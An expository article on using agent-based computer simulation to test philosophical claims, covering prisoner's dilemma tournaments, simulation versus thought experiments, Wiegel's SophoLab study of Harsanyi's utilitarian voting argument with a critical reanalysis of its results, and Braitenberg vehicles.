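# Testing philosophical claims about artificial agents by simulation

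## Simulation, thought experiment and proof

Philosophers make general claims about agents, such as that rational agents can cooperate without anyone enforcing their agreements, that an agent does better if it keeps to its plans, and that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay in existence. One way to test such a claim is to write programs that fit its description, run them together under stated conditions and record what happens. This is part of computational philosophy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Philosophy* (2020) describes as doing philosophy with computers, as opposed to philosophising about them. Much of computational philosophy uses agent-based models. The encyclopedia's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) explains that each simulated individual in such a model follows its own formal rules, and the researcher studies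 what the group does as a result. Before simulation, philosophers could work out what follows from a claim about agents by proving a theorem or imagining a case.

### A small tournament

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. The pay-offs are these, with the row player's points first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
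|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both players defect for this reason, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would have got by cooperating.

Suppose two programs play this game ten times in a row. Always Defect defects in every round. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Each is an agent, a program that receives information about its surroundings (here, the opponent's last move) and chooses actions. An agent's policy is the rule, written or learned, that determines what it does given what it has observed. Its design is everything the builder fixes about it: its code or architecture, its training and its instructions. For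 Tit for Tat, design and policy are nearly the same, because the builder wrote the rule directly. They differ in a program that learns, because the builder fixes a learning procedure and the program develops its policy through practice. The environment is everything outside the agent that affects the results of its actions, including other agents, so Always Defect is part of Tit for Tat's environment. A run is one execution of the simulation from a given starting state with given settings.

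In this run Tit for Tat loses the first round 0 to 5, both programs defect in the remaining nine, and the match ends 9 to 14. Always Defect can never finish a match behind its opponent, because in any round a defector scores either 5 against 0 or 1 against 1. If a second Tit for Tat is added and every program plays each of the others, the two Tit for Tats earn 30 points each from their own match and finish on 39. Always Defect wins both its matches but comes last with 28.

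A parameter sweep, which repeats the runs while changing one or more settings, can show how far that result depends on the mix of programs. Two copies of Tit for Tat each outscore Always Defect when there are up to eleven copies of it, tie when there are twelve and trail when there are thirteen. A single Tit for Tat always trails. Algebra gives the same answers in a case this simple. With *a* copies of Tit for Tat and *b* of Always Defect, each Tit for Tat scores 30(*a* − 1) + 9*b* and each Always Defect scores 14*a* + 10(*b* − 1), so Tit for Tat leads exactly when *b* is less than 16*a* − 20. The formula covers tournaments of every size, but only for these two programs playing ten rounds without errors. If the programs sometimes make errors, learn from their scores or meet only their neighbours, someone has to find a new formula, and there may not be a useful one, but researchers can still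 run the programs.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this kind of tournament famous around 1980, when he invited colleagues to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and Tit for Tat won. The philosopher Aaron Sloman had already argued in *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (1978) that philosophers should try to turn their theories of mind into working programs. From 1990 Brian Skyrms used models of learning and evolution to study how conventions and fair division might arise. Peter Danielson put moral theories into game-playing programs in *Artificial Morality* (1992), and Patrick Grim and colleagues covered a wider range of topics in *The Philosophical Computer* (1998). Philosophers borrowed many of their models from other fields. *Computational modeling in philosophy* (Scheller, Merdes and Hartmann 2022) traces models of the social contract to political science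 and models of scientific learning to economics. Other models began on paper and moved to the computer when someone changed an assumption and could no longer solve the equations.

### What sort of claim is under test

Claims that something is possible are the easiest to support by simulation. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in 1971 that mild preferences could divide a city even without a policy of discrimination. In his model, agents of two types occupy a checkerboard, and an agent moves if fewer than a third of its neighbours share its type. *The computational philosophy* (Mayo-Wilson and Zollman 2021) reproduces an example in which agents end up sharing a type with three quarters of their neighbours on average. One such run is enough to support the claim, even if some of the model's assumptions are false of real cities, so long as the program has no relevant errors and its agents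 fit the description in the claim. Failure to produce the phenomenon is much less informative, because even a hundred failed runs may only mean that the builder tried the wrong settings. Showing that something is impossible requires a proof.

One contrary run refutes a claim that something always happens, but no number of favourable runs proves it. In 2007 Zollman built a model community in which sharing more findings could do harm. His model is a counterexample to what people who make science policy often assume, that honest, truth-seeking researchers always do better by sharing their findings. Other modellers have since questioned how robust his result is. Their criticism bears on how often sharing does harm, but it doesn't show that honesty and truth-seeking alone guarantee a benefit.

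Claims about what usually happens raise a different difficulty, since they mean little until someone specifies the range of cases. In Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's model of opinion, each agent holds an opinion between 0 and 1 and repeatedly moves to the average of the opinions within a certain distance of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a distance of 0.01 leaves many small groups, 0.15 typically produces two groups and 0.25 a single consensus, and the change from two groups to one occurs between 0.22 and 0.26. Because the starting opinions are random, researchers collect many runs at each distance. But to find out whether discussion usually ends in agreement, they also need to know which distances are common among real people, and they can't learn that from more runs.

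Modellers test whether one factor explains another by comparing runs that differ only in the first. In 2013 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked what would have happened in Tajikistan's 2010 polio outbreak if the authorities had vaccinated a wider age range of children. The modellers could fit their settings to the actual outbreak and then change that one variable. One team found that the wider campaign would have had almost no positive effect. A smaller simulated outbreak would have been evidence that the narrow age range was to blame. Without such a fit to data, a model provides only a candidate explanation. Schelling's model identifies one possible cause of segregation in cities, but not how much it contributed in any actual city. Scheller and colleagues observe that philosophers' models often support "how-possibly" explanations of this sort, and warn against overstating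 them.

Running a program can help clarify whether a concept applies to it, such as whether it really promises or is alive, but rarely settles the question. A run can show that a program meets the conditions in a proposed definition. If people who understand the word still refuse to apply it to the program, that counts against the definition. Programming can also show that one word covers several things, as Aaron Bramson and colleagues found with "polarization", which different models measure in different ways. Where no agreed account exists, it is hard to say what a result establishes. Silverman and Bullock (2004) raised this objection to artificial life, the field that builds lifelike processes in software. They argued that it has no widely adopted framework comparable to the one Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave artificial intelligence, yet some of its practitioners hold that simulations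 could settle empirical questions about life.

A claim about what ought to be done needs a premise about what matters, which a simulation cannot supply. Simulation runs can provide evidence for or against the argument's other premises. For example, if someone argues that agents ought to retaliate because retaliation keeps the peace, runs in which retaliation starts feuds count against that reason, and the recommendation then needs a different one.

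### Six uses of thought experiments

Mayo-Wilson and Zollman make the best-known case for simulation as a philosophical method, and they make it by comparison. Philosophers already accept thought experiments. So Mayo-Wilson and Zollman ask what thought experiments are for, and whether a program could do the same work better. They list six uses:

1. Eliciting normative intuitions, such as the judgement that one may not push an innocent person onto the train tracks.
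2. Justifying counterfactual claims. Kant asks what would happen if everyone broke promises when convenient, and concludes that nobody would believe a promise any more.
3. Exploring logical relationships among theses. Edmund Gettier's cases are meant to show that a justified true belief need not be knowledge.
4. Illustrating possibilities and impossibilities, as when Hume supposes that a person could imagine a shade of blue they had never seen.
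5. Distinguishing the reasons or causes that explain something. Philippa Foot compares a judge who frames one man to save five with a driver who diverts a trolley, in order to isolate the difference between doing harm and allowing it.
6. Exploring the dynamics of physical and social systems, as Hobbes did when he described life without a sovereign.

They claim that simulation can be more effective than thought experiments for every use except eliciting normative intuitions. They first explain why some thought experiments work. Following Ernst Mach and Tamar Gendler, they grant that a mental image can contain knowledge that nobody has put into words. Galileo's ball on a frictionless plane is easy to remember, survey at a glance and vary at will, and people can draw on a lifetime of handling objects when they imagine it. Kant's society of promise-breakers has few of these advantages, because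 it contains many people, each with beliefs and intentions, and chance affects what they do. Experience does not help much either, since physical laws hold everywhere while social norms differ from place to place.

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued that a community whose reports were generally false could not count as reporting at all. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman pair this claim with a signalling model by Elliott Wagner (2012), which they retell as a story about humans learning the words of aliens who want to deceive them. If the aliens have two words, no meaningful language develops, as most people would guess. In another version, the aliens have three words, for an object that is closer, farther away or at about the same distance, and they want each situation mistaken for another in a cycle. Under one model of learning, the result is chaos in the mathematical sense. The aliens deceive the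 humans for a while, the humans catch on, and the advantage shifts again, but the slightest error about the present state makes the later turning points unpredictable. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman admit that they did not expect this result.

The example is good evidence that imagination fails even for quite small social systems, but it doesn't show that a program gets them right. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman's case for programs here is that a programmer has to write the assumptions down, where others can criticise and change them. To program Kant's example, a programmer must decide who hears of a broken promise, how long they remember it and what "convenient" means, none of which Kant settles. This is a real advantage, but mainly for questions about the effects that many agents have on one another over time, as Mayo-Wilson and Zollman themselves say. A Gettier case involves only one believer and one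 coincidence, so coding it would not help anyone understand it better.

Kant's example shows the exception for normative intuitions most clearly, because it can prompt two judgements. One is that promising would die out, which is a prediction about a social system that a simulation can test. The other is that a world without promises would be worse, which is an evaluation that no simulation bears on directly. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman also concede that simulations "almost never answer philosophical questions by themselves", and want them used alongside argument, logic, empirical research and thought experiments. Others distinguish more sharply between simulations and thought experiments. El Skaf and Stuart (2025), in *Scientific Models and Thought Experiments*, cite an argument by El Skaf and Cyrille Imbert that a thought experiment and a computational model can sometimes serve the same function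 without being interchangeable as sources of knowledge. Buzzoni (2025), in *Thought experiments, computer simulations, and real world experiments*, also defends a subtle distinction between them.

### Generality, checkability and the number of parts

A proof covers everything that satisfies its assumptions. The one-sentence argument that Always Defect never finishes behind its opponent holds even for opponents nobody has written yet. A simulation covers the runs somebody has made, and any conclusion beyond them is an inference. A thought experiment covers the case described and whatever variations the reader can keep in mind.

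Proof often comes after simulation. In a signalling game where sender and receiver both gain from being understood, Skyrms found by simulation in 1996 that meaningful signals evolve under one form of social learning, and Simon Huttegger gave a more general mathematical proof in 2007. For agents that learn by reinforcement, Skyrms ran simulations in 2006 and a proof followed in 2009. Rule 110, one of Mayo-Wilson and Zollman's main examples, owes its importance to a theorem. The rule switches each cell in a row on or off according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Matthew Cook proved that, given enough cells, it can carry out any computation, which nobody could have learned just by watching it run.

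A proof can be checked step by step, although published proofs leave gaps for specialists to fill. A simulation is easy to repeat, but its steps are hard to follow. According to Beisbart (2021), the philosophical discussion of this problem goes back to Paul Humphreys, who held that the relation between a simulation's inputs and outputs is opaque, roughly because nobody can know all the computational steps in between. Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000) express the same worry in the title *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman answer that laboratory experiments are opaque in a similar way, and that thought experiments can be worse, since people often cannot say why an act strikes them as wrong. They add that coding errors come to light when modellers publish their code or others try to rebuild the model, as Oliver Will and Hegselmann did in 2008 with a model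 of trust and market formation whose results they failed to replicate. This answers the worry about mistakes better than the worry about understanding, because readers can have all the code and reproduce every result without anyone being able to explain why the model behaves as it does.

Simulation can handle more parts than a thought experiment or a proof. A person can imagine a few characters. A theorem can cover a million agents if they are all alike, but the mathematics soon becomes too hard if the agents differ and their differences change. A program can track thousands of agents with different beliefs, goals and acquaintances. The simplifications that keep a problem solvable on paper may also remove the feature being studied. Bedau (1998), in *Philosophical Content and Method of Artificial Life*, gives the example of Elliott Sober's model of how organisms adjust to their surroundings.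 It treats the environment as fixed and each organism as alone in it, whereas real organisms keep changing the conditions to which the others adapt.

### Emergent thought experiments

Bedau calls simulations that model such interactions "emergent thought experiments". As with armchair thought experiments, people use them to work out what would happen if some simple premise held, without modelling a particular natural system in detail, but the answer can be found only by running the simulation. His example is Craig Reynolds's Boids program, in which each simulated bird keeps a minimum distance from nearby birds, matches their speed and direction, and steers towards their centre. Although no rule mentions a flock, the birds form one, which splits to pass a column and rejoins on the far side.

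A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the starting and outside conditions and the rules for the parts, but only by simulation. Such a state is predictable in principle, and a flock's movement involves nothing mysterious beyond the behaviour of the birds. The hardest condition to meet is that no method other than simulation works. Skyrms's signalling results might once have seemed to meet it, until mathematicians found proofs, so a claim that no shortcut exists may reflect the limits of current mathematics.

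Bedau uses the idea against the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. Gould was confident that any replay would take a radically different path, and concluded that evolution has no built-in tendency towards greater complexity. Bedau replies that different paths might still share a general pattern, and that only many replays in a suitable model could reveal it. He says it is a fallacy to declare something possible or impossible because one can or cannot imagine how it would happen. But he admits that nobody had run the experiment, or knew how to build a system whose evolution was as open-ended as life's, so his argument shows that Gould was guessing but gives no reason to think he was wrong.

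Dennett (1995), in *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, told a group of robot builders that they were doing philosophy under a discipline that philosophers lack, because their machines had to work. He also noticed that when the data disappoint them, builders can tinker with the robots until the results fit the point they set out to make. Armchair philosophy does not bring this temptation. Dennett thought such tinkering acceptable for finding out what can work at all, but it is dangerous when used to support a stronger claim. In the tournament above, someone who favours Tit for Tat could get the desired result just by stopping at eleven defectors. The open questions listed for a session on *Artificial Life as Experimental Philosophy* at ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, still include how researchers can speak of "findings" when they make up the rules. Researchers can partly address this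 problem by publishing the sweep along with the favourable run.

A blunter objection is that simulation is not philosophy. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman report hearing it "time and again", once during a job interview. They reply that the critic either describes what philosophers have done so far, which does not settle what they ought to do, or assumes that simulation is not philosophy. This defeats an exclusion by definition, but each modeller must still show that a given program bears on a given philosophical question. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman also argue against leaving modelling to scientists, because scientists are not working on some of the questions and a profession without modellers could not judge the scientific models that its own arguments use. They do not ask every philosopher to learn programming. Zollman granted, in the comments on Daily Nous's *Computer Simulation as “Core Philosophical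 Method”*, that large parts of the profession still regard simulations as heterodox.

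## Turning a philosophical theory into a program

Anyone who tests a philosophical claim by simulation has to show that the program embodies the claim. Vincent Wiegel's Delft doctoral thesis, *SophoLab* (2007), sets out the steps for turning a philosophical claim into a program. The philosophical laboratory he calls SophoLab consists of a method, a logic for reasoning about obligation, knowledge and action, and software that runs groups of agents. His main case is an argument that the economist John Harsanyi made about voting.

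Harsanyi compared two versions of utilitarianism, the view that people ought to produce as much utility, or well-being, as possible for everyone. An act utilitarian chooses the act with the best results, taking what everyone else does as given. A rule utilitarian follows the rule that would have the best results if everybody followed it in situations of that type. In an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Harsanyi imagines a ballot on an important measure, which passes if it gets a majority of the votes cast. A thousand voters strongly favour it, 800 will vote against it, and voting is slightly inconvenient. If the 1,000 are act utilitarians, he argues, each will vote only if he expects exactly 800 other supporters to vote, because his own vote decides the result only in that case. Each knows that this is very unlikely, so most stay at home and the measure fails.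 Rule utilitarians can choose only between a rule that everybody votes and a rule that nobody does, so they all vote and the measure passes.

### Nine steps

Wiegel took his method from Danielson's *Artificial Morality* and Paul Thagard's *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992), two projects that had each turned a theory into a working program. Thagard, a philosopher, studied how one scientific theory replaces another. The nine steps are meant to describe what such researchers already do.

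| Step | What the researcher does | In the voting case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breaks the theory into assumptions, mechanisms and predictions | Utilities, two ways of deciding, and the prediction that rule utilitarians do better |
| 2 | Chooses a concrete situation | A ballot between two parties, with a pay-off for each outcome |
| 3 | Restates the theory in an intermediate conceptual framework | Voters become agents with beliefs, desires and intentions |
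| 4 | Restates the situation in the same framework | Agents hold beliefs about the ballot and form intentions to vote or stay at home |
| 5 | Programs the theory | Agents, groups, games and a referee, written in Java |
| 6 | Programs the situation | Settings such as 48 act utilitarians and 32 rule utilitarians |
| 7 | Runs the experiment and records settings and results | Two rounds of enquiry and one ballot in each run |
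| 8 | Translates the results back into the theory's terms | Scores become claims about which version produces more utility |
| 9 | Confirms, refines or rejects the theory | A verdict on Harsanyi's prediction |

Researchers do not have to take the steps in order. In the voting case, the first attempt at steps 2 to 4 failed, and Wiegel had to go back and add to the theory before he could program anything.

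The intermediate conceptual framework is needed because a computer has no built-in notion of intending, promising or telling the truth. If one agent is to tell another something, the programmer must define what telling consists of and also program the other agent to hear it. A researcher who defined such concepts one at a time would probably end up with some that conflict. A framework such as game theory supplies a consistent set in advance. It is close enough to both theory and code to make it practical to translate the theory into code, though it isn't part of the theory under test and doesn't run by itself. For the ballot, Wiegel used the belief-desire-intention model, which software engineers had adopted from the philosopher Michael Bratman.

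Thagard's framework was connectionism, the study of networks of linked nodes, now usually called neural networks. His theory was that scientists move to a new set of hypotheses when it coheres better with the evidence. In his program, ECHO, every hypothesis and every piece of evidence is a node. If one hypothesis explains another or explains some evidence, the link between them raises their activation, and a link between contradictory hypotheses lowers it. The program recalculates until the activations settle. For the eighteenth-century dispute about burning, Lavoisier's oxygen hypotheses ended with positive activations and Stahl's phlogiston hypotheses with negative ones. Wiegel points out in a footnote that Thagard drew the input from an analysis of Lavoisier's own arguments. The result is therefore weak evidence about why scientists accepted Lavoisier's theory, but ECHO does show that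 explanatory coherence can be defined precisely enough to compute.

Wiegel asks for functional equivalence between the program and the theory it represents, which means that the parts of the program must do the same job as the parts of the theory, even if they are made differently. If a game stands for a moral dilemma, the experimenter should be able to identify the feature of the game that represents the moral choice, and that feature should have all the relevant properties of the choice and no others. The research question determines how finely to divide the theory, so a study of conversation can treat hearing as a single ability, but a study of hearing has to divide it into parts.

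Wiegel also worries that the framework may influence the result. For a given theory and type of situation, he calls a set of frameworks strongly neutral if the theory gives the same results in all of them, weakly neutral if the results differ in size but not direction, and biased if the results conflict. Bias is a particular risk when the framework itself came from philosophy, as Bratman's did, because it may share assumptions with the theory being tested. He therefore thinks every experimenter should aim to repeat an experiment in a second framework. He doesn't report doing this for the voting experiment, and he admits that his own research is less open than he recommends.

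### What the voters would have to know

Each of Harsanyi's act utilitarians decides by estimating how many others will vote, but Harsanyi does not explain where the estimate comes from. Wiegel lists what the rule utilitarians must know: the size of both parties, the number of votes needed, and that all their fellows follow the same rule. There is no such list for the act utilitarians. If each assumes that the others are like himself, his intention depends on theirs, which depend on his, so a program that tried to work out the answer this way would never finish. Danielson's agents ran into a similar loop.

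This looks like procedural impossibility, where a theory yields no decision procedure that can be carried out. Wiegel doesn't go that far, partly because Harsanyi allows that act utilitarians might cooperate by explicit agreement, perhaps at great expense. He instead calls the theory underspecified, which seems right. The regress arises only when an agent works out the others' choices by reproducing their reasoning. An agent with an estimate from another source, such as a poll or the last election, can apply act utilitarianism and get an answer.

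Game theorists avoid the regress by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody would do better by changing only their own. Harsanyi's ballot has at least two if every voter is an act utilitarian. In one, exactly 801 supporters vote, so every one of those votes is necessary and the other 199 people are right to stay at home. In another, no supporters vote, and each is right not to try because a single vote cannot change the result. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, argues without a computer for the general point that when everyone does what act utilitarianism requires, the group may achieve the best result open to it but is not guaranteed to. Harsanyi could therefore say that act utilitarians might lose, but he needed an account of their beliefs to say that they would.

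Wiegel has his agents meet in random groups before the ballot and ask each other whether they are act or rule utilitarians and whether they intend to vote. Each agent then extrapolates from its group to the whole electorate. To give agents an intention to report, the program starts each one with a randomly assigned inclination to vote or not, which might represent upbringing or habit. Act utilitarians lose a little utility when they make enquiries, while rule utilitarians lose none. All of these settings can be adjusted to represent different positions in the debate.

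Wiegel maintains that having agents meet by chance is a weaker assumption than Harsanyi's, which is that rule utilitarians know each other to be rational and alike. But the meetings change the problem, because Harsanyi stipulated in a related example from 1980 that the voters cannot communicate or find out how many others will vote. Wiegel's program examines the exception Harsanyi mentioned, in which act utilitarians succeed by organising themselves at a cost.

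### Pay-offs and decision rules

Harsanyi gave no numbers for his ballot, so Wiegel chose these pay-offs for each agent:

| | Own party wins | Own party loses |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 50 | 10 |
| Votes | 40 | 0 |

A win is worth 40 points to every member of the party, and staying at home is worth 10 to the person who does it. In Wiegel's formula for the act utilitarian's decision, the agent maximises its own utility, whereas Harsanyi's act utilitarians maximise everyone's.

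A calculation that is not in the thesis shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 48 supporters and 32 opponents, and all the opponents vote, so the supporters need 33 votes to win. An agent concerned only with its own score gains 30 points by casting the deciding vote and loses 10 by casting any other, so it should vote only if its chance of deciding the result is above 1 in 4. A utilitarian also counts the 40 points that each of the other 47 supporters would gain and the 40 that each opponent would lose. This makes a deciding vote worth 630 points, so the utilitarian should vote if the chance is above 1 in 64. If the other supporters each vote with a probability of 0.8, the starting inclination in Wiegel's published runs, the chance is about 1 in 51, so the utilitarian votes and the self-interested agent does not.

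The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises the same kind of objection to Harsanyi himself in *Consequentialism and voting* (2014). In Harsanyi's 1980 example, a measure passes only if all 1,000 voters turn out. Harsanyi thought that an act utilitarian would vote only if "reasonably sure" that the other 999 would. Schwarz supposes that each person loses 1 unit of utility by voting and that the group gains 2,000 if the measure passes. An act utilitarian should then vote if there is at least a 1 in 2,000 chance that everyone else will. Schwarz thinks Harsanyi considered only the most likely outcome and should have weighed each outcome by its probability. A commenter replied that act utilitarians might still settle into an equilibrium in which too few of them vote, and Schwarz conceded that standard decision theory does not rule this out.

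Wiegel's agents do not calculate expected utilities in this way. Each compares the number of other voters it expects from its own party with the number it takes to be needed, using one of three rules. They have only numbers in the thesis, but descriptive names make them easier to follow:

- The exact rule (Wiegel's rule 1) is meant to be Harsanyi's. The agent votes only if it expects exactly one vote fewer than the winning number, so that its own would complete the majority.
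- The tolerant rule (rule 2) allows for mistaken estimates. The agent votes if its estimate falls within a set margin of the winning number, and otherwise stays at home.
- The corrective rule (rule 3) has the agent keep its present intention, whatever that is, if the estimate falls within the margin. If the agent expects more voters than that it stays at home, and if it expects fewer it votes.

With a winning number of 41 and a margin of 3.5 on each side, the rules give these instructions:

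| Other voters expected | Exact rule | Tolerant rule | Corrective rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Stay at home | Stay at home | Vote |
| 38 | Stay at home | Vote | Keep intention |
| 40 | Vote | Vote | Keep intention |
| 46 | Stay at home | Stay at home | Stay at home |

### The result, and a check on it

Wiegel reports in detail one run with 48 act utilitarians, 32 rule utilitarians and the corrective rule. The margin was 3.5, the agents exchanged information in groups of 40, and they held six ballots. Before each ballot the act utilitarians made two enquiries, each of which took 1 point off their score. They averaged 243 points, with individual scores between 228 and 288, while the rule utilitarians, as the minority, got nothing. If the rule utilitarians had been the majority, they would all have voted and earned 40 points per ballot, or 240 in total. The act utilitarians did slightly better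 because some of them stayed at home while their party won.

Over many runs, act utilitarians using the exact rule never won, even as the majority, as Harsanyi predicted. With the tolerant rule, they won some ballots. With the corrective rule, they won almost every time they had the majority, once the margin reached about 3.5. This threshold did not seem to depend on population size. Wiegel concludes that, contrary to Harsanyi's claim, act utilitarians can coordinate spontaneously.

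Wiegel does not check how these ballots were won, but the published scores make it possible. Six ballots involve twelve enquiries, which deduct 12 points. A score of 288 is therefore 6 × 50 − 12, which an agent could have earned only by staying at home for all six victories. Since the party won every time, each member received 240 points for the wins and lost 12 for enquiries. An average score of 243 leaves 15 points for staying at home, which at 10 points a ballot is one and a half ballots out of six. So on average, a quarter of the party stayed at home and about 36 of the 48 members voted.

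Thirty-six votes beat 32, but the agents' decision rule sets the winning number at 41, a majority of all 80 agents instead of the votes cast. If a win had required 41 votes, at most seven supporters could have stayed at home each time, and the average could not have risen above about 237, which is less than the rule utilitarians' 240. A second published run, with 12 act utilitarians against 8 rule utilitarians, shows the same mismatch. Its average of 235 implies between 10 and 11 voters per ballot, although a majority of all 20 agents would be 11. The discrepancy also appears in the wording of the exact rule, which makes voter 901 out of 1,800 decisive, whereas Harsanyi's text makes it voter 801.

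The agents seem to have aimed for 41 votes, while the program counted 33 as a victory, so they could fall as many as eight votes short of their target and still win. The victories are real results of the program as it ran, but they don't show how well the agents would coordinate if they aimed for 33, where falling one vote short would lose the ballot. Testing that would require running the corrected program. The mismatch also weakens the apparent confirmation of Harsanyi, because an agent with the exact rule votes when it expects 40 others to vote, which would already be enough to win without it.

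The comparison with 240 depends on another restriction. Harsanyi's rule utilitarians all vote "if mixed strategies are not allowed", that is, if rules cannot require people to vote with a given probability. Wiegel keeps this restriction and acknowledges the objection that rule utilitarians would do better without it. The objection holds for his own pay-offs. If 48 rule utilitarians each voted with a probability of 0.85, they would beat 32 opponents about 99.9 per cent of the time and average about 249 points over six ballots, without making any enquiries.

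### Whether the agents were still act utilitarians

Wiegel defends the corrective rule as a slight change that lets act utilitarians allow for uncertainty. People fall ill or miss trains, so an agent cannot be sure how many others will turn up. This is a good reason to add a margin to the exact rule, but it does not justify the corrective rule's instructions.

If an agent expects exactly 40 other voters and believes that 41 votes are needed, then by its own estimate its vote will decide the ballot. This is the one case in which even Harsanyi's act utilitarian would certainly vote. The corrective rule requires the agent to keep its original intention, so it stays at home if it was already inclined to. If it expects only 20 others, its vote will almost certainly change nothing, yet the rule requires it to vote. Wiegel calls this probably the hardest part of the rule to justify, and replies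 that the stakes may be large enough to outweigh a small chance of changing the result. Sometimes they may be, but an act utilitarian would have to compare the stakes with the chance, while the corrective rule requires the same action whatever they are.

The rule is attractive because a party wins with little effort if all its members follow it. That is close to Harsanyi's own test for a correct moral rule, so the agents' success is better evidence for a flexible kind of rule utilitarianism than for act utilitarianism. Wiegel himself notes that if the margin grows to half the population, the decision rule effectively becomes "vote always", which is the rule utilitarian strategy.

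So the runs did not refute Harsanyi. A modeller nearly always has to add something to a philosophical theory to make it run. The chance meetings are such an addition, because act utilitarianism doesn't specify how voters form their estimates. The corrective rule, however, replaces part of the theory, its account of what an agent should do once it has an estimate. Results that depend on this replacement can't count against the original theory. Harsanyi's argument does have weaknesses in what it assumes about the voters' beliefs and in how it treats small probabilities, but Regan and Schwarz found them without using simulations.

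Wiegel also concludes that act and rule utilitarianism are not really opposed but sit on a single scale, with act utilitarianism suited to information that is easy to get and rule utilitarianism to information that is hard to get. In *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory* (1977), Harsanyi had argued against Richard Brandt and David Lyons, who held that the two theories were equivalent. He thought the basic difference lay in expectation and incentive effects, roughly what people can count on from one another and what they do as a result, and he illustrated these with promise-keeping. He used voting only to illustrate a further effect, coordination. A voting program leaves out the effects Harsanyi considered basic, so it could not show that the theories are equivalent even if their scores always matched.

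### What came from coding and what needed the runs

The gap in Harsanyi's argument became apparent before any ballot took place. A careful reader could have found it, but a programmer could not avoid it, because a program in which an agent compares an estimate with a number must specify where the estimate comes from. Wiegel and van den Berg (2007) list this first among their findings in the abstract of *Experimental Computational Philosophy*, a separate paper on the same experiment.

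But coding did not reveal every gap. A program can run even if its parts use different winning numbers, and its results can depend on details that its author never mentions. Suppose that nobody is initially inclined to vote. After the first enquiry, every agent expects no other voters, so they all decide to vote under the corrective rule. If they all revise their intentions together and then enquire again, they expect the whole party to vote, so they all stay at home and lose. Wiegel reports that act utilitarians win even from this starting point, so his program must handle the timing differently, perhaps by letting agents revise one at a time. He does not describe the order, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess it.

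Several of the reported findings could have been worked out without running the simulation. Wiegel was surprised that rule utilitarians all score the same, but they do so because they all act the same way. The effect of information costs can be found by subtraction, because his act utilitarians always make their enquiries, whatever the cost. In the run with 48 act utilitarians, they averaged 255 points before costs and made twelve enquiries each, so their advantage over a score of 240 disappears once an enquiry costs 1.25 points. The result might have been less predictable if agents could decide that a question was not worth asking.

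The threshold of about 3.5 and the finding that the starting inclination makes little difference under the corrective rule both came from the runs. The least expected result is that agents did better when they exchanged information in groups of an eighth or a half of the population than in groups of a quarter. Wiegel does not explain why or report how many runs the comparison is based on, so the result may be due to chance.

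## What an agent's design tells us about its behaviour

Some of Wiegel's findings about voters follow from the text of his program, while others came only from running it. This difference is easier to see in much simpler agents. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of them in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments about machines made of sensors, motors and wires. Cosma Shalizi points out in a review that engineers could build all of them, and had built very similar devices in the 1940s and 1950s.

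### Two sensors and two wheels

One of the vehicles has a light sensor on each side at the front and a wheel on each side at the back. Each wheel has its own motor, which runs faster when the sensor wired to it receives more light. The builder can wire each sensor to the motor on the same side or the opposite side.

If the wheels are a distance *d* apart and move at speeds *v*L (left) and *v*R (right), the vehicle turns left at a rate of (*v*R − *v*L)/*d* radians per second. A negative rate means a turn to the right. Suppose the wheels are 10 centimetres apart, and each wheel's speed in centimetres per second equals the reading of the sensor wired to it. A lamp ahead and to the left gives readings of 12 on the left and 8 on the right. With uncrossed wires, the rate is (8 − 12)/10 = −0.4, so the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp, at about 23 degrees per second. With crossed wires, the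 left wheel runs at 8 and the right at 12, so the rate is +0.4 and the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp.

The turn then changes the sensor readings. As the uncrossed vehicle turns away from the lamp, less light reaches its sensors and it slows down. The crossed vehicle keeps turning until the lamp is straight ahead and the readings are equal, then speeds up until it hits the lamp.

Some predictions about the uncrossed vehicle require more knowledge than others. We can tell from its design alone that the wheel on the brighter side will spin faster. Whether the vehicle avoids lamps also depends on its environment. If a lamp is exactly in front of it, both sensors give the same reading and it drives straight into the lamp. If it swerves away from a lamp on its left, it may meet another on its right. Someone who knows where the lamps are can still work this out on paper. But if twenty vehicles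 each carry a lamp, every movement changes what the others sense, and the only practical way to find their paths is to run them. If the wheels also slip at random on a rough floor, runs from the same starting point will differ. Unless we can calculate the odds from the way the wheels slip, we can only report a frequency, for example that a vehicle reached the far wall in 83 of 100 runs.

### Uphill analysis, downhill invention

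Braitenberg called the general lesson he drew from his machines the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". According to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a web page about a simulator of the machines, the law is that it is much harder to guess a structure from behaviour alone than to create a structure that produces the behaviour.

A second kind of vehicle helps to explain why. Its wires are uncrossed and light slows its wheels, so each wheel runs at 20 minus the reading of the sensor on its side. The lamp that gave readings of 12 and 8 now produces wheel speeds of 8 on the left and 12 on the right. The earlier vehicle with crossed wires had the same speeds, so an observer who saw only that moment could not tell the two apart. Nearer the lamp, the readings might be 17 and 15. Both vehicles still turn left at the same rate, but the one that light speeds up moves forward at 16 centimetres per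 second and the one that light slows moves at 4. The faster vehicle charges at the lamp, which Braitenberg called aggressive, while the slower one comes to rest near it, which he called loving. If the slower vehicle's wires are crossed, it turns away from the light instead. *Braitenberg Vehicles explore Reality*, a page from a Zurich research group, illustrates this reversal with wiring diagrams.

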